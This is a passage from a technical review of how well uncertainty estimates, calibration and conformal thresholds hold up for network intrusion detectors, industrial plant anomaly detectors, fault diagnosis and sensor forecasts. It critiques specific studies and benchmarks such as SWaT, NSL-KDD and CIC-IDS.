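The same study reports expected calibration errors (ECE) between 0.78 and 0.82 on ToN-IoT, for detectors with 92% to 98% accuracy. An earlier preprint with the same title, by Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023), called these models "well-calibrated (ECE and MCE < 1)" and concluded that they needed no correction. MCE, the maximum calibration error, is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Neither measure can exceed 1, so every classifier passes this test unless its error is exactly 1. The journal version omits that sentence but reports the same values.

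The values are implausible. The lower bound on ECE explained earlier implies that a random forest with 98.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.817 has a mean confidence between 17% and 20%. Equal probabilities across the seven classes would give a mean confidence of 14%. The forest would therefore have to assign nearly equal probabilities to the classes for almost every flow and still choose the right label 98% of the time. This also conflicts with the paper's argument that such models tend to be overconfident.

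The journal version's results for CIC-IDS contain an error. For all six detectors with calibration results, the reported ECE is larger than the MCE, for example 0.860 against 0.835 for the Bayesian network. This is impossible because the ECE is a weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and the MCE is the largest of those gaps.

The most likely explanation is a calculation error, perhaps the mix-up of class probabilities described earlier. Talpini and colleagues offer their code on request, so an assessor could check. The accuracy figures, rejection curves and detection results do not depend on these values and may still be sound. But the study provides no usable evidence that any of its detectors is well calibrated, so it does not justify skipping recalibration.

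### Active learning

*Active learning* uses the model to select which examples an expert labels next. On ToN-IoT, Talpini and colleagues started with 100,000 labelled flows, about 1% of the training set. They then repeatedly added the 100,000 flows on which the model's epistemic uncertainty was highest, and retrained the model each time.

The Bayesian network reached its full-data score with about 11% of the labels, while the standard network and DDU needed about 35%. Choosing flows to label by epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing by total uncertainty or at random. This differs from the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues described earlier, in which total uncertainty did better on two tabular datasets. On CIC-IDS, the corrected Bayesian network needed about 9% of the labels.

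The saving is smaller than it first appears. The random forest needed only about 10% of the ToN-IoT labels when it chose flows at random, so a simpler model gave the same benefit without an uncertainty estimate. Moreover, 11% of that training set is about 1.1 million flows, which would take an analyst roughly 3,000 hours to label at ten seconds per flow. The experiment shows that many flows in a large dataset are redundant, but not that a security team could train a detector with a few hundred well-chosen labels.

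### Detecting unknown attacks from packet contents

A flow record is complete only when the connection ends, which may be too late to block an attack. In *Uncertainty-Quantified, Robust Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Wong, Berenbeim and colleagues (2023) instead classified individual packets, using up to 1,500 bytes of each packet's contents. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to draw many sets of weights for each network.

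Each set of weights gives a packet a certainty score, the difference between its two highest class probabilities. A packet therefore has a whole distribution of scores. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of numbers tends to be higher than another, compares this distribution with the scores of earlier correct predictions. The system flags the packet as unknown in either of two cases:

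- its scores differ significantly from those of correct predictions overall
- its scores are compatible with correct predictions of more than one class, although a packet can belong to only one

In the main test, Wong and colleagues removed all five denial-of-service classes, which made up 58% of the packets, from the CIC-IDS data. The best of their four HMC models flagged 89.1% of the removed packets at the 5% significance level and 86.9% at 0.1%.

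The paper does not report how many known packets the system also flagged, and a system that flagged 87% of all traffic would get a similar result. The significance levels neither measure nor limit false alarms. Under the second rule, a stricter level makes it harder to rule out a class, so the system flags more packets. Under the first rule, a familiar packet with unusually high certainty may also differ from the average correct prediction. The result is promising only if the false-alarm rate is low, and an engineer would have to measure that before using the method.

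HMC also had mixed effects on ordinary classification. With no classes removed, it raised the fully connected network's accuracy at classifying packets as attack or benign from 92.0% to 98.1%, but lowered its accuracy at naming the exact class from 77.6% to 72.9%. Wong and colleagues deliberately left the networks untuned, and they describe the HMC versions as computationally expensive.

Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, also work with packet contents but avoid repeated sampling. A neural network compresses each packet into a few features, which a set of decision trees uses to classify the packet. A separate model learns to predict whether the classification is wrong, using the classifier's inputs and extra information such as its class probabilities. On two datasets, this model consistently identified unreliable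 predictions better than entropy or the gap between the two highest class probabilities.

The second model can correct for the classifier's recurring mistakes, such as confusing two similar attacks. But it learns from labelled errors, and a new attack may cause errors unlike any in its training data.

### Calibration when new attacks appear

In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi (2026) measured calibration directly on two benchmarks. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a 1999 dataset, and its official test file contains 17 attack types missing from the training file. UNSW-NB15, published in 2015, has the same attack categories in both files. For each benchmark, Alalawi tested the detectors first on held-out parts of the training file, then on the official test file.

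The three models were logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence. None is a neural network, although the last layer of a neural classifier has the same form as a logistic regression.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE). The last two columns show the ECE on the official test file after each of two corrections: temperature scaling, which used labelled data from the training file, and isotonic regression, which used a quarter of the official test file.

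| Dataset and model | Training file | Official test file | After temperature scaling on old data | After isotonic regression on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| NSL-KDD, random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| NSL-KDD, XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| UNSW-NB15, logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
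| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.009 |

All three models were well calibrated on data like the training data, but their expected calibration error rose to between 0.17 and 0.21 on new attack types. Testing only on familiar data would not have revealed this problem. Correcting the probabilities with old data did not help, and it made the random forest's probabilities clearly worse.

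XGBoost made dangerous errors, giving many of the unfamiliar attacks a high probability of being benign. It detected only 8% of the "remote-to-local" attacks, in which an outsider tries to gain access to a machine.

A general measure of shift would not have predicted the difference in calibration between the two benchmarks. Alalawi trained a separate classifier to tell training-file records from test-file records. Its AUROC was 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15, so both test files differed noticeably from their training files. An alarm that only detects changes in traffic could therefore go off on both, although calibration failed badly on only one.

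The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so Alalawi also ran a more controlled test on UNSW-NB15, removing one attack family at a time from the training data and measuring how often XGBoost still recognised that family as an attack. For six of the seven families, the detection rate stayed at 98% or higher. For the seventh, Fuzzers, which send malformed or random input to find weaknesses, the rate fell from 90% to 40%. The model gave these flows an average benign probability of 0.59.

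Fuzzers was also the family hardest to tell apart from benign traffic. Another family was less like the other attacks than Fuzzers was, so novelty alone did not explain the failure. Alalawi calls the link between resemblance to benign traffic and failure an association, since it rests on one failing family in one dataset. But it is consistent with the earlier wine test, in which distance-based methods failed on unfamiliar samples that lay close to the training data. An attack that resembles normal traffic is the most likely to get a confident "benign" label.

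### What a hundred new labels can repair

Isotonic regression with 100 labelled flows from the NSL-KDD test file cut XGBoost's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.206 to 0.047. With 500 flows, ECE fell to 0.035, and further labels brought little or no improvement. Using the full quarter of the test file (5,636 flows) also raised the detection rate for remote-to-local attacks from 8% to 55%.

Such a sample would be much harder to collect at a real site. Over half of the flows in the NSL-KDD test file are attacks, so each sample of 100 contained 57 attacks, far more than a random sample of real traffic would. Even so, the samples included only four to eight of the 17 new attack types and no attacks from the rarest class. The remedy described earlier, adding recorded attacks and correcting for the base rate, works only for attacks that someone has already identified.

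Recalibration also cannot separate flows that the model confuses. When Alalawi included Fuzzers in the recalibration sample, the detection rate for that family fell from 40% to 34%.

Most of the savings came from moving the alert threshold. The table gives XGBoost's average cost per flow on NSL-KDD when a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

| Score and threshold | Cost per flow |
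|---|---|
| Original score, threshold 0.5 | 1.97 |
| Original score, threshold 1/11 from the cost formula | 1.65 |
| Original score, threshold tuned on labelled new data | 0.13 |
| Recalibrated score, threshold 1/11 | 0.13 |

Tuning one threshold thus reduced the cost as much as recalibrating all the probabilities. For the random forest it reduced the cost more, to 0.11 compared with 0.18 for recalibration. Recalibration is still worthwhile when the site needs to identify the type of attack, or when its costs change often and it wants to compute each new threshold from the formula.

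The saving depends heavily on the test set's artificial mix of traffic. About 43% of the test flows are benign, so raising an alert on every flow would cost only 0.43, a quarter of the cost of using the original score with the formula's threshold. The tuned threshold's cost stayed at 0.13 even when a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, which implies that almost all of its cost came from false alarms. It must have flagged roughly 25% to 30% of benign flows. At a site with a million mostly benign flows a day, that would be at least 250,000 false alarms. The result is good evidence that an old threshold can fail on new traffic, but the tuned threshold would be unusable in practice.

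*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure of old thresholds. On traffic from a later period, detectors with conventional features still had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, but at their fixed thresholds they detected only 8% of attacks. A new threshold could recover much of the lost detection performance.

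Changing the threshold helps little when a detector's scores no longer rank attacks above benign traffic. In the same study, a detector that used new entropy-based features had an F1 score of 0.965 on CIC-IDS 2017. On the 2018 dataset in the same series, its F1 fell to 0.606 and its AUROC to 0.53, close to random guessing. In another test, the detectors found none of the attacks from unseen families, yet their overall F1 stayed above 0.998 because the largest class dominated the score.

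### Neural networks under a shift in malware

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) studies conformal detection when attackers manipulate the traffic. It notes that the earlier transformer-based detectors it reviews do not address calibration under distribution shift. Alalawi describes two other detectors from 2026 with measured calibration. Ganesh and colleagues compared four corrections for a generative-AI detector on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, but fitted them only on data derived from the training file. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier scores of Youssef's CALIBURN, a detector for continuous traffic, on several benchmarks.

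Studies of malware classification come closer to repeating Alalawi's tests with neural networks. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) combines ten neural networks with a set of decision trees to label Windows programs as benign or malicious. The system, trained on the EMBER collection from 2017 and 2018, was 99.2% accurate on a collection from 2019 and 2020, but only 72.2% accurate on UCSB, which consists mainly of *packed* programs, whose code is compressed or encrypted. Accuracy thus suffered far more from a change in how attackers disguise programs than from two years of ordinary change.

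They then tested rules for accepting or rejecting each prediction. The baseline rule computes a conformal p-value from the predicted probability and accepts the prediction if the p-value is high enough. Their own version computes the p-value from the entropy of the ten networks' predictions. They chose each threshold to balance the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong ones rejected.

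On the packed programs, the new rule lowered the incorrect acceptance rate from 22.8% to 16%. Judging by the paper's other measures, this rate is the share of wrong predictions that the rule accepted as reliable. The improvement is useful, but the rule still accepted about one in six wrong predictions.

When the data had not shifted, ensemble uncertainty was worse than the predicted probability at identifying wrong predictions. On EMBER, the best threshold on ensemble uncertainty accepted 233 of 1,496 wrong predictions, while a threshold on the probability accepted 147 before calibration and 96 after. An engineer could therefore use the calibrated probability for routine cases and add ensemble uncertainty as a check for unfamiliar ones, provided that tests on shifted data support this.

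The study's F1 score for packed programs needs checking. It is identical to the accuracy, 72.16%, but the reported precision of 98.4% and recall of 71.2% imply an F1 of about 83%, if precision, recall and F1 all refer to the malware class.

*Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result. When the types of malware changed, a neural network's accuracy was 57.7%, and its confidence distinguished correct from wrong predictions no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Every calibration method compared did worse than leaving the network uncorrected. This agrees with Alalawi's finding that corrections fitted on old data do not reliably transfer, and extends it to a neural network.

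### Limits of the benchmarks

The "new" attacks in NSL-KDD date from the 1990s, and the traffic in UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS is about a decade old, so none of these benchmarks can contain the AI-generated scripts that US agencies warned about in August 2026.

The traffic is also artificial. Alalawi notes that both benchmarks in the study contain simulated traffic from a single test network, and Wong and colleagues describe the same problem in datasets commonly used in the field. A test network has fewer kinds of users, devices and faults than a real company, so its benign traffic is probably more uniform. That would make attacks easier to recognise and leave less unusual but harmless traffic to cause false alarms.

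Attacks are also far more common in these datasets than in real traffic, making up 64% of ToN-IoT, 57% of the NSL-KDD test file and 17% of CIC-IDS. A false-alarm rate that looks harmless on such data can produce mostly false alerts in operation, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed.

Removing a class from training only roughly simulates a new attack. The removed class comes from the same test network as the others and may resemble them, which could explain why six of Alalawi's seven families remained easy to detect. Talpini and colleagues always removed the rarest classes, not the ones most like benign traffic. Real attackers have a reason to imitate benign traffic, so detection rates averaged over removed classes probably overestimate how often new attacks would be detected.

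Alalawi leaves open whether effects of this size occur in live networks. A site can check by running the detector alongside its existing system for several weeks, recording every score but taking no automatic action. Analysts then label the highest-scoring flows to find out how many alerts are false.

Finding the missed attacks is harder. If analysts check 1,000 random flows that raised no alert and find no attack, the true share of attacks among such flows could still be as high as 0.3%. That upper limit is almost useless when only 0.01% of all flows are attacks. The site therefore also needs to stage attacks on its own network, including some that imitate its normal traffic, and measure how many the detector finds at the chosen threshold.

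## Evidence from anomaly detection and fault diagnosis in industrial plants

Plants rarely have recordings of attacks on their own equipment, and serious faults happen too seldom to supply many examples. Most anomaly detectors therefore learn only from normal operation and raise an alarm when new readings depart from it. Published evidence of how well this works comes mostly from small test plants, test benches and simulations, with few results from operating plants.

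### How a plant anomaly detector works

The steps are the same whether the detector reconstructs the current readings or forecasts the next ones:

1. Train a network on a period of normal operation.
2. At each time step, subtract the computed value for each sensor from the measured one.
3. Divide each error by that sensor's normal scatter.
4. Combine the errors into one anomaly score, such as their average square or the largest of them.
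5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The choice in step 4 determines which events the detector can find. Suppose a plant has 51 sensors with independent, normally distributed errors, and an attack causes an error of five standard deviations in one of them. The average squared error rises from about 1 to 1.47. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold must be 1.73, so the detector misses the attack. If the score is instead the largest single error, the threshold is 4.3 standard deviations and the detector catches the attack. The average works better for weak disturbances spread across many sensors.

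The threshold is one source of uncertainty because, as Hennhöfer and colleagues point out, the false-alarm rate it will produce is usually unclear until the detector is in service. Conformal p-values solve this problem only while the plant behaves as it did during calibration. Another source is the scatter in step 3, which differs between sensors and often grows with load.

Operating modes missing from the training data are harder to deal with. Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*, describe a sunlight-heated receiver on top of a tower. A low surface temperature is normal while the receiver preheats, but during power production it may mean a failure. A detector trained only on power production could therefore raise a false alarm every morning during preheating.

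### SWaT and similar test data

Much of the research uses SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working water-treatment plant built in Singapore for security research. Its 2015 dataset contains readings taken every second from 51 sensors and actuators, over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. It lists 41 attacks, 36 of which had a physical effect. In one, the attackers opened a valve for 15 minutes to make a tank overflow.

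WADI comes from a water-distribution network at the same institution. It has 123 channels and covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. HAI combines real control equipment with a simulated power plant, and Tennessee Eastman is a simulation of a chemical process.

Normal operation in SWaT changed between the training and test periods. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) reports that the conductivity sensor AIT201 read 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in training but 168 to 267 in the test period. A backup pump that never ran in training also came on during normal operation in the test period. A detector trained on this data will treat the pump's start as an anomaly, although the pump is working as intended. In WADI, the top reading of one flow sensor rose from 2.3 to 3.3 cubic metres an hour. *CANDI* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting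 detectors during use, also shows shifts in SWaT's test data.

The labels have problems too. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), only 33 of the 36 attacks have usable labels for the equipment attacked, and the times of one attack match no entry in the official list. An attack's effects can also appear minutes after it starts and continue after it ends, so a correct alarm may count as a false one. The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) found single time steps labelled normal between two anomalous stretches in the Tennessee Eastman data, and these may be labelling errors.

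*Position* (2024), a critique of research on time-series anomaly detection, recommends that researchers stop using SWaT as a benchmark. The recommendation relies partly on a private communication, but SWaT's shifts in normal behaviour and its label errors are documented well enough to support caution. SWaT can still be a useful test of false alarms, because a plant detector has to cope with changes in normal behaviour.

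### Scores that flatter detectors

Most SWaT studies report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged time steps that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous time steps that the detector flags). According to the 2024 survey, a single attack of almost ten hours makes up about 65% of the anomalous time steps. A detector that found this attack and nothing else, without any false alarms, would have an F1 of

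2 × 1 × 0.65 / (1 + 0.65) = 0.79

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, show with real detectors that a small difference in F1 can accompany a large difference in the number of attacks found. An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs the readings, had an F1 score of 0.72 and found five attacks. Their own network, which learns how the sensors influence one another, scored 0.77 and found 15.

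*Point adjustment* inflates detectors' scores even more. Under this rule, a detector that flags one time step of an attack gets credit for every step in it. Suppose a detector flags 1% of all time steps at random. The average SWaT attack lasts 550 seconds, so the chance of flagging it at least once is 1 − 0.99^550, or 99.6%. Recall is then close to 1. About 12% of the test steps are anomalous, so precision is 12/(12 + 0.88) = 0.93 and F1 is about 0.96. Without the adjustment, the detector's F1 would be 0.02. *Position* also uses random predictions to test this rule.

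Rankings of detectors can change with the metric, the tuning or the test procedure, as they did in several earlier studies cited by *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). The number of separate attacks found and the false-alarm rate together are more informative than F1.

### Bayesian autoencoders

A Bayesian autoencoder is a set of autoencoders with different plausible weights. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, use it to estimate how far to trust each "normal" or "anomaly" verdict:

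1. Compute an anomaly score from each of M autoencoders.
2. Convert each score into an anomaly probability p_m, for example the share of training scores below it.
3. Rescale so that a score at or below the training average gets a probability of zero.
4. Take the average of p_m × (1 − p_m) as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the p_m as epistemic uncertainty.

The rescaling in step 3 is essential. Without it, a typical normal reading, whose score is higher than half of the training scores, gets an anomaly probability of 0.5 and so the greatest possible uncertainty. On data from a hydraulic test rig, rejecting uncertain verdicts improved accuracy in 42% of runs without the rescaling and in 95% with it.

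The two parts in step 4 add up to p × (1 − p), where p is the average anomaly probability. Rejecting the verdicts with the highest total uncertainty therefore means rejecting those with an average probability near 0.5. A reading far outside the normal range gets a probability near 1 and almost no uncertainty, whatever caused it.

The experiments covered four hydraulic faults and defective parts from a forging facility. Accuracy here is the geometric mean of the share of anomalies found and the share of normal cases correctly identified. On the hydraulic data, a ten-member ensemble scored 93.5% without rejecting any predictions, and a single autoencoder scored 85.2%. Averaged over different rejection rates, their scores were 96.7% and 88.1%. Rejection added about three points to each, so the ensemble's advantage came mostly from better detection and only slightly from better uncertainty estimates.

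On the forging data, the ensemble scored 84.7% and the single autoencoder 83.9%. That test had only seven defective parts, so one more miss would lower the detection rate by 14 points. Yong and Brintrup also chose the score conversion that gave the best test results, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

The method does not guarantee a false-alarm rate, and its probabilities can be misleading if read as one. If the average training score is at the 60th percentile, a reading at the 80th percentile gets a rescaled probability of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5. An alarm threshold of 0.5, the lowest that Yong and Brintrup suggest, would then flag about 20% of normal readings. Missed anomalies count in the accuracy score, but Yong and Brintrup do not report how many the detector rejected and how many it confidently labelled normal.

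*Towards trustworthy cybersecurity operations using Bayesian Deep Learning to improve uncertainty quantification* (2024) applies the Bayesian autoencoder to two network datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017. It adds a noise estimate that varies with the input, where Yong and Brintrup had used a single fixed value. The aim is to reduce the number of false alerts that security teams process, which is a weaker goal than guaranteeing a false-alert rate.

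### Conformal autoencoders

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, use conformal prediction to set an autoencoder's alarm threshold, and keep adjusting it during use because plant data change over time. They report that the detector found both accidental and attack-related anomalies in a public dataset while the false-alarm rate stayed controlled. The basic guarantee is proven under exchangeability, but the benefit of the continuing adjustment has only been shown empirically. Neither the guarantee nor the adjustment limits missed events. A plant would need labelled attacks to do that, comparable to the labelled fires available to Sandireddy.

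Koistinen and colleagues tested a conformal threshold on SWaT and measured both false alarms and missed attacks. They applied the threshold to the increase in the anomaly score from one ten-second window to the next, so that a long attack does not set off an alarm in every window. Their target false alarm rate of 0.1% allows about one false alarm every three hours.

On the 2015 data, the detector had the promised false-alarm rate of 0.1% and found 20 of the 36 attacks with physical effects. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 had found 15 attacks with four times the false-alarm rate. The F1 score still fell from 0.77 to 0.03, because the detector raised only one or two alarms per attack and left most of the attack's time steps unflagged.

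Some of the 20 detections were probably luck. A version that used only summaries of network traffic was credited with nine detections at the same false-alarm rate, but its alarms pointed to the wrong controllers. In the sensor version, 15 of the 20 detections identified a device that the attack had targeted or directly affected. Others came late, including one 38 minutes after the attack began. The detector gave no alarm when attackers raised a level reading by one millimetre a second, perhaps because the score never jumped.

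The promised false-alarm rate did not hold on data recorded at the same plant in 2017. The rate rose to about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour, and the sensor AIT201 was a repeated source of them. Recalibrating with the 2017 data restored the rate on recordings from 2019, but the detector could no longer find attacks effectively, which monitoring false alarms alone would not have revealed. A model retrained on the 2017 data had the same problem.

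Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one false alarm every six months can be too many. A conformal threshold for that rate would need at least six months of normal data.

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use forecasts from a large pretrained model instead of training a network for each plant. Their method learns from the model's past predictions how to weight older errors when setting the alarm limits. The anomaly score is again a p-value. However, any limit that adapts to recent errors can also adapt to a slowly worsening fault, and so miss it.

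Coverage guarantees for individual components do not guarantee the same coverage for the whole plant. If label sets for four components each have 95% coverage and miss independently, the chance that all four are right is only 81% in a single cycle and 13% across ten cycles. Bùi therefore calibrates on the largest error across all components in a block of cycles, so that the guarantee covers the whole block (*Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*).

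### Deep ensembles for fault diagnosis

An anomaly score shows that something is unusual, whereas diagnosis has to identify the faulty part. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, use several ensembles, each of which predicts one measurement from others in the same part of the machine. The difference between the measured and predicted values is a *residual*. For each time sample and residual, the system makes one of three decisions:

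- "out of range" if the ensemble members disagree more than a limit set on the training data
- "fault" if they do not, and the residual exceeds 2.58 times the predicted standard deviation
- "no conclusion" otherwise

The factor 2.58 corresponds to a 1% false-alarm rate if the errors follow a normal distribution. The table gives the share of normal samples that triggered a false alarm, then the share of fault samples for which "no fault" remained a possible diagnosis.

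| System | Fixed threshold | Varying threshold | Varying threshold and range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pair of water tanks | 4.3% / 14.2% | 1.2% / 15.1% | 1.2% / 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust treatment, in a workshop | 15.0% / 36.5% | 3.8% / 47.9% | 3.7% / 50.9% |
| Petrol engine, on a test bench | 2.5% / 34.6% | 0.5% / 35.9% | 0.5% / 38.4% |

The system's false-alarm rate was near or below 1% for the tanks and the engine, but 3.7% for the truck. The 1% target applies to each residual, and the system gives a false alarm when any one of them does, so the truck's residuals may each still meet the target. An operator would nevertheless experience the 3.7% rate.

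Missed detections rose in every system, and "no fault" remained a possible diagnosis for about half of the fault samples from the truck. A lasting fault may still raise an alarm later, but the comparison does not include time to detection.

Nearly all the reduction in false alarms during normal operation came from the varying threshold. The range check instead stopped residuals from reacting to faults in parts of the machine that they were not meant to monitor. For the tanks, it cut such wrong alarms from 9.1% to 2.2%. However, the check can also dismiss a real fault as unfamiliar data.

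A one-class support vector machine, a simpler range check that draws a boundary around the training inputs, did better than the ensemble on two of the three systems. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that ensemble members may all ignore an input that had little influence in training, so an unusual value there causes no disagreement. The boundary uses every input but becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows, which may be why the ensemble did better on the engine. Kafunah (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware fault diagnosis for safety-related industrial systems*, instead adds artificial unfamiliar data to the training set, with case studies on steel plates and truck failures.

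### Two operating solar plants

Estievenart and colleagues tested their thresholds at two operating solar plants, on five months of data from one and six from the other. Infrared cameras photograph the receiver every one to five minutes, and a neural network estimates how likely each image is, given the previous 30. The system labels images with low anomaly scores as normal and those with high scores as anomalous, and passes those in between to an expert. To choose the two thresholds, the engineer

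1. lists many possible pairs
2. tests each pair on labelled images, to see whether the data rule out a false-alarm rate above 10%
3. keeps the pairs that pass after a correction for the number of tests
4. picks the one with the lowest sum of miss rate, false-alarm rate and share passed to experts.

The procedure is meant to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. If the engineer tries 100 pairs, the correction requires each one to pass at a level of 0.001. Even a pair with no false alarms then needs at least 66 normal images to pass, because 0.9^66 is just under 0.001. The test assumes that the images are independent, but photographs taken minutes apart are not. Estievenart and colleagues also used the calibration images to decide when to stop training, which weakens the guarantee.

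The false-alarm rate reportedly stayed under control at both plants, and few images went to experts. This is the best evidence here that a promised rate can hold outside a laboratory. But a 10% false-alarm limit is loose. A camera that takes 120 to 600 images in a ten-hour day could produce 12 to 60 false alarms, up to 40% of the 150 alarms a day that one operator can reasonably handle.

Much less is known about missed events. The raw images came without labels, and even the plants' experts do not know every type of failure in advance, so a failure they overlooked would not count as a miss. The deployment analysis gives no separate miss rate. It shows that a network trained at one plant did worse at the other and that training on both brought no improvement, so each plant seems to need its own data and its own test.

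### Telling a fault, an attack and a new operating mode apart

High uncertainty shows that a reading is unfamiliar or noisy, but not why. In *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications* (2021), Zhou, Droguett and colleagues tested a Bayesian network for bearing diagnosis on random numbers, a fault type missing from its training data, and readings from faulty sensors. The network's uncertainty helped detect all three, and the right response to each was to call an expert. Burger proposes using a sudden widening of the prediction interval as an early warning, but either noise or unfamiliar conditions can cause this too, so the expert needs other evidence to find the cause.

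A physical balance equation is one source. For a tank,

inflow − outflow = floor area × rate of rise

If a tank has a floor area of 2 m², an inflow of 3 m³ an hour and an outflow of 1 m³ an hour, its level must rise by 1 m an hour. If staff run a second inlet pump for the first time and the inflow doubles, the detector may report an unfamiliar state. If the level then rises by 2.5 m an hour, the rise still matches the flows, which suggests a new operating mode and not a leak or a broken sensor.

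Small faults take time to detect with this equation. A leak of 0.2 m³ an hour reduces the rise by only 1.7 cm in ten minutes. If each reading has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 cm, which is larger than the effect of the leak. After two hours, the leak has reduced the rise by 20 cm. Flow meter errors also add up over that time, so the alarm limit has to allow for them.

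A second level sensor and the record of control commands narrow the cause further:

| Balance equation | Two level sensors | Commands | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Agree | Planned by operators | New operating mode |
| Holds | Agree | Unplanned or from an unknown machine | Attack or operator error |
| Fails | Agree | Normal | Leak or faulty flow meter |
| Fails for one level sensor | Disagree | Normal | Faulty or falsified level sensor |

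These are starting points for an investigation. An attacker who falsifies several readings consistently can satisfy the equation, and a jammed valve can look the same as one an attacker has closed.

Network traffic can help detect attacks that sensor readings miss. Koistinen and colleagues detected 20 SWaT attacks from sensor readings alone, 22 from network traffic that included message contents, and 26 from both together. This approach may not work in plants that encrypt those messages, because traffic summaries without the contents did not work.

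Larger machines need many such checks. Mohammadi and colleagues derive them from the equations that describe the machine. A three-tank system in their study has 12 equations and 10 unknowns, so engineers can check the sensors against one another in several ways. Each check involves different parts, so the pattern of alarms shows which part is faulty. This works only if the networks learn the real physical relationships. For one residual in the two-tank simulation, the network learned a coincidental correlation, and the residual kept raising alarms for a fault that should not have affected it. Where engineers can write a simple balance equation, they should use it directly rather than train a network to learn it.

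Engineers should treat an "out of range" result as a possible fault or attack until someone identifies the cause. They should also leave data from that period out of retraining and recalibration, or the detector may learn to treat the fault as normal.

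## Prediction intervals for sensor values after deployment

A forecast of a sensor value is easier to check than a fault alarm, because the sensor usually reports the actual value soon afterwards. An engineer who logs the prediction intervals and the readings can count how often a reading falls outside its interval. When researchers do this with data from a later period or a new source, they often find that far more readings fall outside than the stated coverage allows.

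### Stated and actual coverage

Four studies of 90% intervals show how much the result depends on where the new data come from.

*SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) predicted the tensile strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment. It used boosted decision trees, not a neural network, and corrected the intervals with conformalized quantile regression. Steel strength is not a live sensor value, but the 1,636 records come from many sources, so the team could withhold a whole source at a time.

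*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) estimated carbon monoxide levels from five inexpensive sensors, using a statistical model that was also not a neural network. A separate reference analyser supplied the true values in 2004 and 2005.

The other two studies use neural networks. *OmniST* (Vashishtha, 2026) forecasts fine-particle pollution at 37 stations in Delhi up to 30 days ahead. *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) forecasts demand at each point of three water networks, but its data come from a simulator.

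| Predicted value | Model and data | New cases | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel strength | Boosted trees, collected records | Random records | 91.0% |
| Steel strength | Same | Unseen grades | 83.1% |
| Steel strength | Same | Unseen steel families | 76.1% |
| Steel strength | Same | Unseen sources | 37.6% |
| Carbon monoxide | Statistical model, field data | Weekends, after calibration on weekdays | 86.7% |
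| Carbon monoxide | Same | Autumn, after calibration in spring | 75.1% |
| Carbon monoxide | Same | Spring 2005, after calibration in spring 2004 | 43.7% |
| Delhi pollution | Neural network, field data | Unseen stations | 91.4% |
| Delhi pollution | Same | Second half of the year, after calibration in the first | 75.8% |
| Delhi pollution | Same | Final third of that year | 49.8% |
| Water demand | Neural network, simulated data | New simulated years | 89.4–90.2% |

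The intervals met or nearly met their target when the new cases resembled the calibration data. This includes the water result, because the test years come from the same simulator as the training years. Conformal correction still mattered there, because on the largest network, intervals based on the recent variance of the forecasts covered only 83.4% of the true values.

In the steel study, interval width gave almost no warning that coverage had fallen. When the test records came from unseen sources instead of being chosen at random, the mean width rose by 9%, from 378 to 412 megapascals, while the miss rate rose from 9% to 62%. Volkov and colleagues also simulated data in twelve groups and withheld two groups at random. Coverage averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between runs, so an average from published studies is a poor guide to coverage at one new site.

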